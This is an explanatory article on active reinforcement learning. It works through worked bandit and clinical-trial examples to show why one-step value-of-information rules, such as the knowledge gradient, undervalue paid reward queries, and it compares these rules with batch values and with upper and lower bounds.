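# Why one-step value-of-information rules misjudge when to query rewards

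## What is an agent buying when it pays to see a reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward. In textbook versions, the agent sees every reward for free. In active reinforcement learning, the agent still earns a reward for every action, but it sees the number only if it pays a fixed fee, the query cost. Each time, it has to decide whether seeing the reward is worth the fee.

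*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) introduces the problem with a medical trial of two treatments. The treatments are cheap, but a doctor has to judge whether they worked, which costs £5,000 for each additional patient. After 200 patients, the average results differ very slightly, and someone must decide whether to continue the trial. Standard methods for running such a trial consider only the estimated difference between the treatments and ignore the £5,000 cost.

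The same structure appears wherever a person has to judge the outcome. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, use the example of content moderation, where a system must act on a short-lived message immediately and a paid human can judge only later whether it acted well. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, point to the evaluation of generative AI, where almost anyone can check a short factual answer but checking a legal argument or a long derivation takes an expert. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) trains language models with a reinforcement learning method that includes selectively buying human labels.

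### The model and its objective

The simplest version is the active bandit. A bandit problem (the name comes from slot machines) is a repeated choice among K actions, called arms, each with its own unknown average reward. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper first presented at a 2016 workshop, add a query cost c, the same for every arm and every round. Write Rₜ for the reward in round t, and let Qₜ be 1 if the agent pays to see it and 0 if not. Over a known horizon of n rounds the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

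(R₁ − cQ₁) + (R₂ − cQ₂) + … + (Rₙ − cQₙ).

This sum includes every reward, whether or not the agent sees it. A patient's recovery counts even if no doctor records it. The fee therefore buys only information, which can increase the total only by improving the agent's later choices. The formula also requires c and the rewards to be in the same unit, so whoever runs the trial must first say how many pounds a recovery is worth.

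The fee makes the problem harder. In an ordinary bandit, an agent loses little reward by testing two nearly equal arms, but in an active bandit every test costs at least c, however close the arms are. Krueger and colleagues measure the effect by regret, the shortfall from an agent that always picks the best arm and never pays. In the worst case, regret grows like n^(1/2) in an ordinary bandit and like n^(2/3) in an active one. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 versus 10,000 over a million rounds. Tucker and colleagues prove that no algorithm can beat a worst-case rate of c^(1/3)n^(2/3).

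If an agent in a bandit skips a query, it enters the next round with the same beliefs and one round fewer in which to use anything it might learn. A query that wasn't worth paying for therefore doesn't become worthwhile later. The best plan is to query for some number of rounds and then stop for good, so deciding when to query reduces to deciding when to stop. Schur and colleagues prove a general form of this result, in which the fee may differ from arm to arm. Any policy's paid rounds can be moved to the front without losing information, because the agent learns nothing in the unpaid rounds. The agent can then pick at random one of the actions the old policy would have played unpaid and repeat it to the end, with no higher expected regret.

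Schulze and Evans also define the problem for environments with states. The agent's action in each state determines the next state, perhaps with some randomness, and the reward depends on both state and action. The agent knows the possible states and actions, the horizon and c, but not the rewards or the transitions (the rules by which one state leads to another). It sees transitions for free and pays only to see rewards. The objective is the same sum as before, but the stop-for-good pattern no longer holds, because a reward may be worth seeing in one state and useless in the next.

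Two models related to active reinforcement learning differ from it in what the fee can buy. In active reinforcement learning, the fee always reveals the reward of the action the agent took, but no other rewards. In the "paid observations" model, which *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) studies, the agent may pay c for each arm it wants to look at, including arms it did not play. Monitored Markov decision processes, which *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies, are more general. A separate process, the monitor, determines which rewards the agent can see, and some may never be visible. For example, if a human supervisor leaves the room, the task stays the same and the agent still earns rewards, but it cannot pay to see them.

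### How one observation changes a belief

To value an observation, the agent needs to represent its beliefs before and after seeing it. For rewards that are either success (1) or failure (0), it usually does this with a Beta distribution over the unknown success rate, which *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) calls a very standard choice across Bayesian work. The distribution has two positive parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/(a + b). Each success the agent sees adds 1 to a and each failure it sees adds 1 to b, while an unseen reward changes neither.

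Beta(1,1) treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and its mean is 1/2. One success turns it into Beta(2,1), with mean 2/3, and one failure turns it into Beta(1,2), with mean 1/3. Before looking, the agent gives each result probability 1/2, so the expected mean after looking is still 1/2. Whatever the prior, the agent can expect an observation to change its estimate, but the average change is zero. Later observations change the estimate less. At Beta(50,50), a success moves the mean from 0.5 to only about 0.505.

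### What the observation is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after an observation instead of before it, ignoring the observation's cost. Suppose a clinic has an established treatment known to work 60% of the time and a new one about which it holds a Beta(1,1) belief, which gives an expected success rate of 0.5. With no further information, the clinic would use the established treatment. If it first sees one result of the new treatment, a success (probability 1/2) raises that treatment's expected success rate to 2/3, and the clinic switches. After a failure, it stays with the established treatment. Its expected success rate is now the average of 2/3 and 0.6, about 0.633, so the observation is worth about 0.033 successes for each later patient.

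This quantity is never negative. Whatever result the clinic sees, it can still choose the option it would have chosen without seeing it. The clinic's estimates after seeing the result average out to its estimates before, so sticking with that option would yield, on average, what it already expected. Picking the better option after each result does at least as well, and does better only if at least one possible result would change the choice.

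*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013, originally 1991) shows the same thing for medical diagnosis. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds C/(C + B), where C is the harm of treating a healthy patient and B is the benefit of treating a sick one. With C = 1 and B = 3, the threshold is 0.25. A test that would move the probability from 0.6 to either 0.8 or 0.4 gives the doctor a good deal of information about the patient but is worth nothing, because the doctor treats either way.

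The clinic can still be unlucky, because the guarantee holds only on average under the clinic's own beliefs. If the new treatment's true success rate is 0.4, an early success will lead the clinic to abandon the better option.

Decision analysts distinguish two versions of the quantity. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, written for health modelling, defines the value of sample information as the expected benefit of a specific set of data, such as results from one patient or fifty, and the value of perfect information as the expected benefit of learning the unknowns exactly. The second is an upper limit on the first, because a sample can't be more informative than exact knowledge. Suppose the clinic's known treatment has success rate k and the new treatment's rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the clinic could learn the new rate before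 choosing a treatment, it would expect a success rate of (1 + k²)/2. Subtracting the success rate it expects without that information gives the value of perfect information, shown in the last column below.

| Known rate of the established treatment | Choice without looking | Choice after one success | Choice after one failure | Value of one observation, per later patient | Value of perfect information, per later patient |
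|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | new | new | new | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | either | new | established | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | established | new | established | 0.033 | 0.080 |
| 0.7 | established | established | established | 0 | 0.045 |

In the first and last rows, a single result cannot change the choice, so its value is exactly zero, even though the clinic would gain from knowing the truth.

The price also has two parts. To see a result for the new treatment, the clinic must give it to a patient, whose expected outcome drops by 0.1 if the known rate is 0.6. The full price of the observation is therefore c + 0.1. If 30 patients follow, the observation is worth 30 × 0.033, or one extra success, so the clinic should buy it whenever c is below 0.9. An observation on the last patient is worth nothing, because there are no later choices to improve. An agent that tries the worse-looking option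 without querying the result takes the expected loss and learns nothing. Thus, as Krueger and colleagues note, a bandit agent should play an arm it believes inferior only if it also pays to see the result.

### Why the usual methods of exploration never pay

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent sees the result of every action it takes, so anything that leads it to try unfamiliar actions also makes it learn. When the agent must pay a fee c to see a reward, it can try an action without learning what the action earned. Taking an action with a query earns the same reward and leads to the same next state as taking it without one, but costs c more. Three of the best-known exploration methods judge a query only by what it earns, so they always rank it below the same action without a query.

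The first is optimism, where an agent adds a bonus to the estimated reward of whatever it is unsure about, then acts as if the inflated estimates were true. Normally this corrects itself, because the agent goes after the inflated reward, sees the real one and lowers its estimate. But an agent that treats its estimates as true has no reason to query a reward, so Schulze and Evans conclude that it never does.

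*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example in which an agent starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which carries a penalty. It begins with the same high estimate for both coins. Pushing the button seems to bring only the penalty, and the left coin is nearer, so the agent takes that coin without pushing. It earns the small reward but does not see it, so its estimate stays high and it keeps taking the left coin forever. The best policy also skips the button and goes straight to the large coin, but the agent cannot find that policy without pushing the button at least once.

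Thompson sampling uses random draws instead of a bonus to make the agent explore. The agent draws one complete description of the environment from those it still considers possible, then does whatever would be best if that description were correct. But in every description it could draw, a query costs c and changes nothing else, so the agent never queries.

Q-learning works without a model of the environment. For each state and action, the agent estimates the total reward that will follow, and after each step it moves that estimate towards the reward received plus the best estimate for the next state. If we treat "act and look" and "act without looking" as separate actions, the true value of the first is always lower by c, so the better the agent learns these values, the more consistently it avoids looking. Random exploration will still make it look sometimes, but no more often when it has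 a lot left to learn.

All three methods fail because they assign value to what happens in the environment, while a query changes only what the agent believes. Schulze and Evans show that if the agent's beliefs count as part of the state, the problem becomes an ordinary planning problem in which a query can lead to a better state. The familiar methods are still useful for choosing actions, but something else must decide whether to pay for a query. Tucker and colleagues, for example, use optimism or Thompson sampling to choose the arms and a separate formula, based on the horizon and c, to set how many rewards to buy. If that decision is to respond to what the agent knows, it needs an explicit estimate of what the information is worth.

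### The one-step rule

Krueger and colleagues state the principle that an agent should query when the expected value of sample information exceeds the fee, c. The difficulty is deciding what that value should include. An observation may be useful by itself, or because it and later observations together change the agent's decision. The one-step rule, also called myopic or greedy, counts only the first kind of use. It values a query as if no other could follow, and recommends paying if that value exceeds c.

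Heckerman and colleagues describe the procedure as builders of medical expert systems used it. For each available test, compute the expected result of running that test and then acting at once, minus the test's cost. If no test is better than acting immediately, act. Otherwise, run the best one and start again.

People accept the shortcut because the full calculation is feasible only in small problems. The number of possible sequences of tests grows exponentially with the number of tests, and even a fixed set of 20 yes-or-no tests has more than a million possible patterns of results. Krause and Guestrin (2014) prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that just computing the value of a set of observations is #P-complete, which puts it in a class of counting problems with no known efficient method. This holds even in naive Bayes models, where observations are independent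 once the hidden cause is known. Exact planning for an active bandit with success-or-failure rewards, K arms and n rounds involves on the order of n^(2K) belief states. That is 10^48 for six arms and 10,000 rounds, a size Krueger and colleagues use in their experiments, while the one-step rule needs only a few averages per arm.

The one-step rule is also inconsistent with its own assumptions, as Heckerman and colleagues observe. The agent makes one observation assuming it will be the last, then runs the calculation again and may make another.

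## How can one observation be worth nothing when several are worth a lot?

Under the one-step rule, an agent makes an observation only if a single result could change what it does next. If no single result could, it stops observing, even when two or three results together would have changed its choice. A small active bandit shows how much reward the agent can lose this way.

The bandit has a safe arm that always pays 0.7 and a second arm that pays either 1 or 0. The agent holds a Beta(1,1) belief about the second arm's success rate. There are n = 1,000 rounds, and seeing a reward costs c = 1. This is the clinic's problem, in which an established treatment works 70% of the time, with a horizon and a fee added. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) studies nearly the same pair of options, one of known value and one with a uniform prior, for a program that must decide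 how many simulations to run before it commits to a move. Each simulation costs only a fixed fee, whereas the agent in the active bandit must also play the second arm to see each result from it.

### One observation, then two

Before any query, the agent expects 0.5 from the second arm, so it plays the safe one. A success would raise the second arm's estimated mean to 2/3, and a failure would lower it to 1/3. Both are below the safe arm's 0.7, so the agent keeps playing the safe arm whatever it observes. The observation doesn't change the agent's later rewards, so it is worth zero however many rounds remain.

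A single query with nothing after it changes the agent's expected total by −1.2, because the agent pays the fee of 1 and gives up an expected 0.2 by playing the second arm instead of the safe one. Even if the fee c were 0, the agent would still lose an expected 0.2 and gain nothing.

This arithmetic is correct for an agent that will only ever see one result. But suppose the agent has already seen one success, so its belief is Beta(2,1), with mean 2/3. It now expects a second success with probability 2/3. That success would raise the mean to 3/4, and the agent would switch arms and gain 0.05 per round. The next observation is therefore worth 2/3 × 0.05, or about 0.033, per later round, which is about 33 over the remaining 998 rounds. To get it, the agent gives up about 1.03 (the fee plus the small gap between 0.7 and 2/3).

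A one-step rule would recommend that second purchase, but an agent that follows the rule never gets to make it, because it would first have to buy an observation that the rule values at zero. The first observation is valuable only because it has a 50% chance of making the second one worth buying. Krueger and colleagues rejected greedy rules in active bandits for this reason, arguing that one more data point usually leaves the agent's favourite arm unchanged, so a greedy agent undervalues information and stops querying too soon.

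### The value of a batch

To value several observations together, suppose the agent commits in advance to a batch. It plays the second arm for m rounds, pays to see every reward, and then picks one arm for the remaining n − m rounds. The batch value, v(m), is the expected rise in the best posterior mean (the highest mean reward under the agent's updated beliefs) for each remaining round.

The first step is to find the probability of each possible number of successes, s. One way to simulate a round is to draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and count a success if it falls below the arm's success rate. Under a Beta(1,1) belief, the success rate is itself a uniform draw. The rate and the m draws are therefore m + 1 independent uniform numbers, and the rate is equally likely to have any rank among them. Since s is the number of draws below the rate, it takes each whole-number value from 0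 to m with probability 1/(m + 1).

After s successes and m − s failures, the belief is Beta(s + 1, m − s + 1), with mean (s + 1)/(m + 2). The agent switches only if this mean is above 0.7, and it gains the difference. Averaging over the possible values of s gives

v(m) = [1/(m + 1)] × the sum over s = 0, …, m of max(0, (s + 1)/(m + 2) − 0.7).

With m = 6, for example, the possible means run from 1/8 to 7/8. Only 6/8 and 7/8 are above 0.7, by 0.05 and 0.175, so v(6) = 0.225/7, or about 0.0321.

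The net gain from the batch is (1,000 − m) × v(m) − 1.2m. The 1.2 is the fee plus 0.2 of lost reward for each test pull. The 0.2 applies to every pull in the batch because the agent expects 0.5 from each one before it has seen any results.

| Observations in the batch, m | Successes needed to switch | v(m), per later round | Gain over the later rounds | Price of the batch | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
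| 1 | impossible | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0167 | 16.6 | 2.4 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0250 | 24.9 | 3.6 | 21.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.0267 | 26.6 | 4.8 | 21.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.0286 | 28.4 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.0321 | 32.0 | 7.2 | 24.8 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.0364 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.0403 | 39.5 | 24.0 | 15.5 |

A batch of six observations has the highest net value, just ahead of seven. Net value is positive for every batch size from 2 to 33 and negative from 34 upwards. A one-step rule evaluates only m = 1, where net value is also negative.

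Perfect information about the second arm would be worth 0.045 per round, as in the clinic's table, or 45 in total. The best batch nets a little over half of that, and an agent that could stop testing after early failures would do better.

With probability 5/7, a batch of six pulls gives too few successes and the agent returns to the safe arm. In those cases the test leaves it 8.2 worse off on average, because it has paid 6 in fees and earned 2 from the six pulls instead of 4.2. With probability 2/7 it switches, and then expects to gain about 0.11 per round for 994 rounds, or about 112. The one-step calculation leaves out this second case because no single result can make the agent switch.

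### More is sometimes worth more than proportionally more

Later observations can be worth making even when the first isn't, because information doesn't always have diminishing returns, as people often assume it does. In this example, the first observation adds nothing to v(m), the second adds 0.0167, the third 0.0083, the fourth 0.0017, the fifth 0.0019 and the sixth 0.0036. The increments are uneven because the agent needs a whole number of successes to switch. The fourth observation adds very little because the agent then needs four successes out of four instead of three out of three.

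A later observation can also add no value: v(7) and v(8) both equal 1/30. After seven observations, an eighth can at best bring the second arm level with the safe one, at a mean of 7/10, and a tie gives the agent no reason to change its choice. An agent that had paid for seven observations and had to commit to an eighth before seeing the results would gain nothing from it.

Frazier and Powell, in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, studied how to divide a limited number of measurements among several alternatives before choosing one. They pointed out that the marginal value of information is not concave, meaning that an extra measurement can be worth more than the one before it. They therefore concluded that, when many alternatives look identical, it is often better to ignore some completely than to test them all equally.

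The same thing happens in the bandit if we add more arms. Suppose there are six untested arms, each with a Beta(1,1) belief, alongside the safe arm at 0.7, and the agent can make six observations. If it observes each arm once, no arm's expected reward can rise above 2/3, which is still below the safe arm's, so the six observations are worth nothing. Two observations on each of three arms are worth 0.035 per later round, and six on a single arm are worth 0.032. Three on each of two arms are worth 0.044, the most of these options, even though the agent learns nothing about the other four arms.

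### When the value is exactly zero

Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016), in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, proved a general condition for one observation to have zero value. They studied the knowledge gradient, the expected rise in the best posterior mean after one more observation, in ordinary bandits where the agent sees every reward. The condition also applies to active bandits because it depends only on how an observation changes beliefs.

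Suppose the agent is thinking of observing one arm, whose mean is μ, and the best of the other arms has mean r. Let w be the weight of the agent's belief about the observed arm, which for a Beta(a,b) belief is a + b. If the agent sees a reward y, the arm's mean moves from μ to (wμ + y)/(w + 1). Write L for the lowest possible reward and U for the highest. Then:

- If the arm is trailing (μ is below r), the observation is worth zero exactly when (wμ + U)/(w + 1) ≤ r. Even the best possible reward would not put the arm in front.
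- If the arm is leading (μ is at least r), the observation is worth zero exactly when (wμ + L)/(w + 1) ≥ r. Even the worst possible reward would not drop it behind.

The proof uses two facts. After the observation, the agent will choose the arm with the higher mean, and the observed arm's new mean, M, equals its old mean, μ, on average.

For a trailing arm, the agent would get r without looking and the larger of r and M after looking. Its gain is therefore the larger of zero and M − r, and the value of the observation is the average gain. Since the gain is never negative, the average is zero only if the gain is zero for every result the agent could see. M increases with the reward, so it is enough to check the highest possible reward. If that reward leaves M at or below r, every reward does, and the observation is worth nothing. If it raises M above r, the gain is positive with positive probability,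 so the observation has positive value.

If the arm is already leading, the agent expects μ without looking. Since μ is the average of M, the agent can compare its options after each result, when it can either stay with the arm and expect M or switch and expect r. Looking helps only when M falls below r, and the gain is then r − M. Otherwise the gain is zero. The average gain is therefore zero only if M never falls below r, which the agent can check by calculating M after the lowest reward.

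The clinic's table has one zero of each kind. In one case, the new treatment trailed an established treatment that worked 70% of the time, and in the other, it led one that worked 30% of the time.

The same proof shows that a batch of m rewards is worth zero exactly when even m rewards at the most extreme value could not change the choice. For a trailing arm with success-or-failure rewards, the smallest number of straight successes that could change the choice is the first whole number above w(r − μ)/(1 − r). In the 0.7 example, this expression is 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33, so two successes are needed.

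Whether an observation can be worth exactly zero depends on whether rewards have limits. Rewards that follow an exponential distribution have a minimum of zero and no maximum, so observing a leading arm can be worth exactly zero, but observing a trailing arm cannot. Gaussian rewards have no limits in either direction, so some result could always change the choice, though the value can still be tiny. Edwards and colleagues note that an earlier paper described the knowledge gradient as always positive but considered only Gaussian rewards.

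### Zeros can also send the agent to the wrong arm

With success-or-failure rewards, a success raises an arm's mean μ by (1 − μ)/(w + 1) and a failure lowers it by μ/(w + 1). When success is rare, the upward step is larger, so one success can lift a trailing arm past the leader more easily than one failure can drop the leader behind.

Suppose an agent's beliefs are Beta(1,3) about one arm and Beta(1,4) about another, with means of 0.25 and 0.2. The first arm has the higher mean and the agent knows less about it, so it is the more attractive arm for both immediate reward and learning. But a failure on the first arm would only lower its mean to 0.2, level with the other, so one observation of it is worth zero. A success on the second arm would raise its mean to 1/3, which is 0.083 above the first arm's, so that observation is worth 0.2 × 0.083, or about 0.017 per later decision. In an ordinary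 bandit with more than three decisions still to follow, the knowledge gradient selects the second arm.

Edwards and colleagues call such an arm dominated, and the optimal policy for an endless bandit with discounted rewards never plays one. In their simulations with success-or-failure rewards, the knowledge gradient got worse as they lowered the prior success rates of all the arms, until it fell behind a greedy policy that plays the arm with the highest mean. Forbidding dominated choices removed much of the loss. So a false zero can stop an agent from looking, or cause it to look somewhere less useful.

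### Stronger beliefs make more zeros

The two steps also imply that a stronger prior widens the range of cases in which one observation is worth nothing. An observation of an arm with a Beta(a,b) belief has positive value only if the highest mean among the other arms, r, lies strictly between the arm's mean after a failure, a/(a + b + 1), and its mean after a success, (a + 1)/(a + b + 1). This window has width 1/(a + b + 1), whatever the arm's mean. It covers a third of the range from 0 to 1 for Beta(1,1) and about a hundredth for Beta(50,50).

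The table keeps the second arm's mean at 0.5 and the safe arm at 0.7, and strengthens the belief about the second arm.

| Belief about the second arm | Mean after a failure | Mean after a success | Successes in a row needed to pass 0.7 | Value of perfect information over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.333 | 0.667 | 2 | 45 |
| Beta(2,2) | 0.400 | 0.600 | 3 | 23 |
| Beta(5,5) | 0.455 | 0.545 | 7 | 6.0 |
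| Beta(10,10) | 0.476 | 0.524 | 14 | 1.2 |

One observation is worth zero in every row, but acting on that zero loses much only near the top of the table. With Beta(2,2), the best fixed batch has seven observations and a net value of about 2.6. With Beta(5,5), no fixed batch is worth its cost, because the shortest one that could change the choice costs 8.4 and even perfect information is worth only 6.0. With Beta(10,10), perfect information is worth slightly less than the cost of a single test, so the agent is right to refuse under any plan. A one-step rule returns zero in all four cases, so the agent can't tell from that result alone whether testing more than once would be worthwhile.

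But a strong belief doesn't always make refusal right. If the second arm has a Beta(50,50) belief and the safe arm gives a reward of 0.51, a success would raise the second arm's estimate only to about 0.505, so one observation is again worth exactly zero. But the arms are now so close that the second could easily be the better one, and perfect information would be worth about 15 over 1,000 rounds. At a fee of 1, that is too little to cover the many observations the agent would need. At a fee of 0.05, a batch of 50 observations would gain nearly 7, against 3 in fees and lost reward, but a one-step rule would still value the first one at zero.

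### An agent can walk into a zero

Every observation adds weight to a belief, so an agent can start outside the region of zeros and enter it by learning. Suppose an agent has two untested arms, both with Beta(1,1) beliefs, and no safe arm. If the first observation is a success, the agent keeps that arm and expects 2/3. If it is a failure, the agent uses the other arm and expects 1/2. The average is 0.583, up from 0.5 without the observation, so over 1,000 rounds a one-step rule recommends querying at a fee of 1.

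After that one observation, any single further observation is worth exactly zero. Suppose the agent saw a success, so the tested arm has mean 2/3 and the untested arm 1/2. A failure on the tested arm would lower its mean to 1/2, and a success on the untested arm would raise its mean to 2/3. Either result would only tie the two arms, so the agent would gain nothing by switching. The same holds if the first result was a failure. An agent that follows the one-step rule therefore makes one observation and then stops for good, however long the horizon is. Perfect information at that point would still be worth 1/12 of a success per round, or about 83 successes over the remaining 999 rounds.

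Hay and colleagues saw this in an experiment with 25 success-or-failure arms, in which a program could buy as many samples as it liked before making one final choice. They measured loss as the shortfall from the best arm plus the money spent on samples, averaged over 1,000 trials, for a wide range of sampling costs. As samples got cheaper, the one-step rule's loss levelled off, because the program soon reached a point where no single sample could change its choice. Hay and colleagues say the rule stops too early because it often takes more than one result to change a decision, much as in the examples above.

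The problem also arises outside bandits. Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014), in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, considered a company that pays online workers to label items as positive or negative and takes the majority view as the true label. Their example has three items, all starting from uniform priors. The first has two positive labels, the second has one positive and one negative, and the third has one positive. One more label would raise the chance of classifying the second item correctly by 3/16, but would not raise it at all for the first or third.

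The third item shows why. The company is 75% confident that the majority would call it positive. One more label would raise this to 87.5% if positive (probability 2/3) or lower it to 50% if negative (probability 1/3). Neither result would give the company a reason to change its answer, so its expected accuracy would stay at 75%. Two more labels would raise expected accuracy to 81.25%, because both could be negative, which would change the answer.

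The company has a fixed budget to spend, so it keeps buying labels even when the rule values the next one at zero. Chen and colleagues proved that this can waste the money. If the prior counts are whole numbers and ties go to the first item on the list, a company using the knowledge gradient buys one label for each item whose prior is evenly balanced. After that it buys labels only for the first item, even if the budget is unlimited. Breaking ties at random prevents this, but the company then often spreads its labels almost as if it had chosen items at random.

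## What do the common one-step rules count, and what do they leave out?

A one-step rule can undervalue an observation by leaving out later decisions that the observation would improve, or later observations that the agent could combine with it. Writers call both faults "myopic". Heckerman and colleagues use the word for missing observations, while *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* uses it for missing decisions. An agent can make up for missing decisions by multiplying the observation's value by the number of decisions still to come. Missing observations are harder to correct for, because the rule may value an observation at zero, which multiplying doesn't change.

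### What each rule counts

Write μᵢ for the mean reward of arm i under the agent's current beliefs, and μ* for the highest of these means. If the agent plays arm i and sees the reward, the highest mean may change. The knowledge gradient of arm i is the expected rise:

νᵢ = E[highest mean after seeing one reward from arm i] − μ*.

The next-decision value is νᵢ, the gain on one later choice. The offline knowledge gradient is the same number. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (Reyes and Powell, 2020) distinguishes offline learning, in a laboratory where a poor result does no harm, from online learning, in the field where every result counts. A laboratory that will pick one final design has only one decision to improve, so νᵢ needs no multiplier. An active bandit is an online problem, and an agent that uses the offline number there counts the gain for only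 one future patient, even if there are a thousand.

The online knowledge gradient corrects this. With n decisions still to make, it gives each arm the score

μᵢ + (n − 1)νᵢ

and picks the arm with the highest score. The multiplier is n − 1 because the agent has already chosen the current arm by the time it sees the result. As Edwards and colleagues explain, the formula treats the current decision as the last chance to learn. After it, the agent plays whichever arm then has the highest mean until the end. In an active bandit we also have to subtract the fee, so the agent should pay to see arm i when

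(n − 1)νᵢ > c + (μ* − μᵢ).

The right-hand side is the observation's full price, the fee plus the expected lost reward.

The batch value, v(m), is the value of making m observations of one arm, with m fixed in advance. It is a special case of the value that *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (Wang and Powell, 2016) defines for any fixed allocation of measurements among several alternatives. The non-myopic value also accounts for the agent's ability to decide after each result whether to make another observation.

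| | Benefit for one later decision | Benefit for all later decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **One observation** | Next-decision value, or offline knowledge gradient: νᵢ | Online knowledge gradient: (n − 1)νᵢ |
| **Several observations** | Batch value for a single final choice: v(m) | Batch value over the horizon, (n − m)v(m), or the full non-myopic value |

To compare the rules, take 1,000 rounds, a fee of 1 and a second arm with a Beta(1,1) belief. Suppose first that the safe arm's reward is 0.6, as in the clinic's original choice. Then ν is about 0.033, and the full price is 1.1. An agent that counts only the next decision compares 0.033 with 1.1 and doesn't query. But the same observation is worth 33.3 over the 999 later rounds, so the agent should clearly query.

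If the safe arm pays 0.7, ν is exactly zero, and so is 999 times ν.

| What the agent counts | Safe arm pays 0.6 | Safe arm pays 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| One observation, one later decision | Gain 0.033, price 1.1: refuse | Gain 0, price 1.2: refuse |
| One observation, all later decisions | Gain 33.3, price 1.1: pay | Gain 0, price 1.2: refuse |
| Best fixed batch, one later decision | Gain 0.069, price 9.9: refuse | Gain 0.032, price 7.2: refuse |
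| Best fixed batch, all later decisions | Gain 68.5, price 9.9: pay | Gain 32.0, price 7.2: pay |

Over the full horizon, the best batch has nine observations in the 0.6 case and six in the 0.7 case. The third row uses the same batches. Only an agent that accounts for both several observations and all later decisions gets both cases right.

The next-decision value is a poor guide in almost any active bandit. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, one observation can improve a single choice by at most 1/4 on average. The improvement reaches 1/4 when both arms have a mean of 1/2 and the observation moves one of those means to 0 or 1. An agent that uses this rule therefore never queries when the fee is above 1/4, even if a million rounds remain.

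Discounting can produce a milder form of the same mistake. If an agent multiplies each later reward by a further factor γ, the multiplier n − 1 becomes γ/(1 − γ) in an endless problem. That is 99 for γ = 0.99 but only 9 for γ = 0.9. If the designer of an agent with 1,000 real rounds ahead picks 0.9 out of habit, the agent in the 0.6 case would value the observation at 0.3 and refuse to give up 1.1 for it. With γ = 0.99, the agent would value the observation at 3.3 and give up the 1.1.

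### Valuing computations and bits

The same two ways of valuing information exist for programs that compute before they act. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) distinguishes the dynamic value of a computation, which assumes the program will make the best use of any later computations, from its myopic value, which assumes the program will stop after the next result. If only the quality of the final choice matters, and loss is the shortfall from the best option, the myopic value equals the knowledge gradient. Tuisov excludes bandits in which the actions that produce information also earn rewards, which are the problems that need a horizon multiplier.

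Scoring queries by how much the agent learns, regardless of whether it changes a decision, would avoid some false zeros but also lead to some queries that aren't worth making. One result from an arm with a Beta(1,1) belief carries about 0.28 bits of information about the arm's success rate. That figure is the same whether the safe arm's reward is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.99, but at 0.99 even perfect information would add only 0.05 to the expected total reward over 1,000 rounds. Tuisov constructs problems in which the computation with the largest information gain has an arbitrarily small fraction of the best available decision value.

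### A lower and an upper bound

The online knowledge gradient can be far too low, but it is a lower bound on what the agent can achieve, as long as the agent counts the full price.

Compare every plan with never querying, which earns an expected nμ*. The simplest plan with a query is to play arm i, pay to see the reward, and then play the arm with the highest mean for the other n − 1 rounds. It earns μᵢ − c in the first round and (n − 1)(μ* + νᵢ) afterwards. Compared with never querying, the agent gains

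(n − 1)νᵢ − c − (μ* − μᵢ).

The Bayes-optimal policy is at least as good as any other plan, including this one and never querying, so its gain is at least this amount and never below zero.

An agent that knows every arm's true mean from the start and pays no fees can expect at least as much reward in each round as any agent that has to learn. The best achievable gain is therefore at most n times the value of perfect information per round.

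In the 0.6 case, the lower bound is 32.2 and the upper bound is 80. We can tighten the upper bound slightly, because a real agent must give up some reward to make at least one observation and gains nothing from it in that round. Even if that observation revealed everything, the agent would gain only 999 × 0.08 − 1.1, or 78.8. In the 0.7 case, the bounds are 0 and 43.8. The fixed batches in the table raise the lower bounds to 58.6 and 24.8, respectively.

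The online knowledge gradient therefore errs in only one direction. When it recommends querying, querying is better than never querying, given the agent's beliefs. A recommendation not to query shows only that one particular plan is not worth its cost. To confirm that recommendation, the agent needs an upper bound on the net value of querying that is at or below zero.

Whether the bounds settle the question depends on the safe arm's value and the number of later rounds. With the safe arm at 0.6, refusing is right if 13 or fewer rounds follow, because even perfect information cannot cover the cost of a single test. Paying is right if more than 33 rounds follow, because the one-query plan makes a profit. The bounds leave the question open only for 14 to 33 later rounds. With the safe arm at 0.7, refusing is right for up to 26 later rounds. From 27 onwards, the bounds never settle the question,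 because the lower bound stays at zero however long the horizon is.

In Tuisov's equations, the myopic value is a lower bound on the dynamic value at every stage, because the program can always stop. The best continuation is therefore never worse than stopping immediately, which is what the myopic value assumes. The same argument works in an active bandit if "stop" means playing the arm that currently looks best for all remaining rounds without querying any rewards.

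The bound fails if the agent ignores the lost reward. In the clinic example with 30 patients to follow, an observation at a fee of 0.95 would then seem to gain 0.05, but the one-query plan loses 0.05.

### Perfect information about one reward

For environments with states as well as actions, Krueger and colleagues tried two rules that err in the opposite direction. Both estimate how much an agent would gain by learning the exact mean reward for one action in one state. They differ in what the agent knows about the other rewards.

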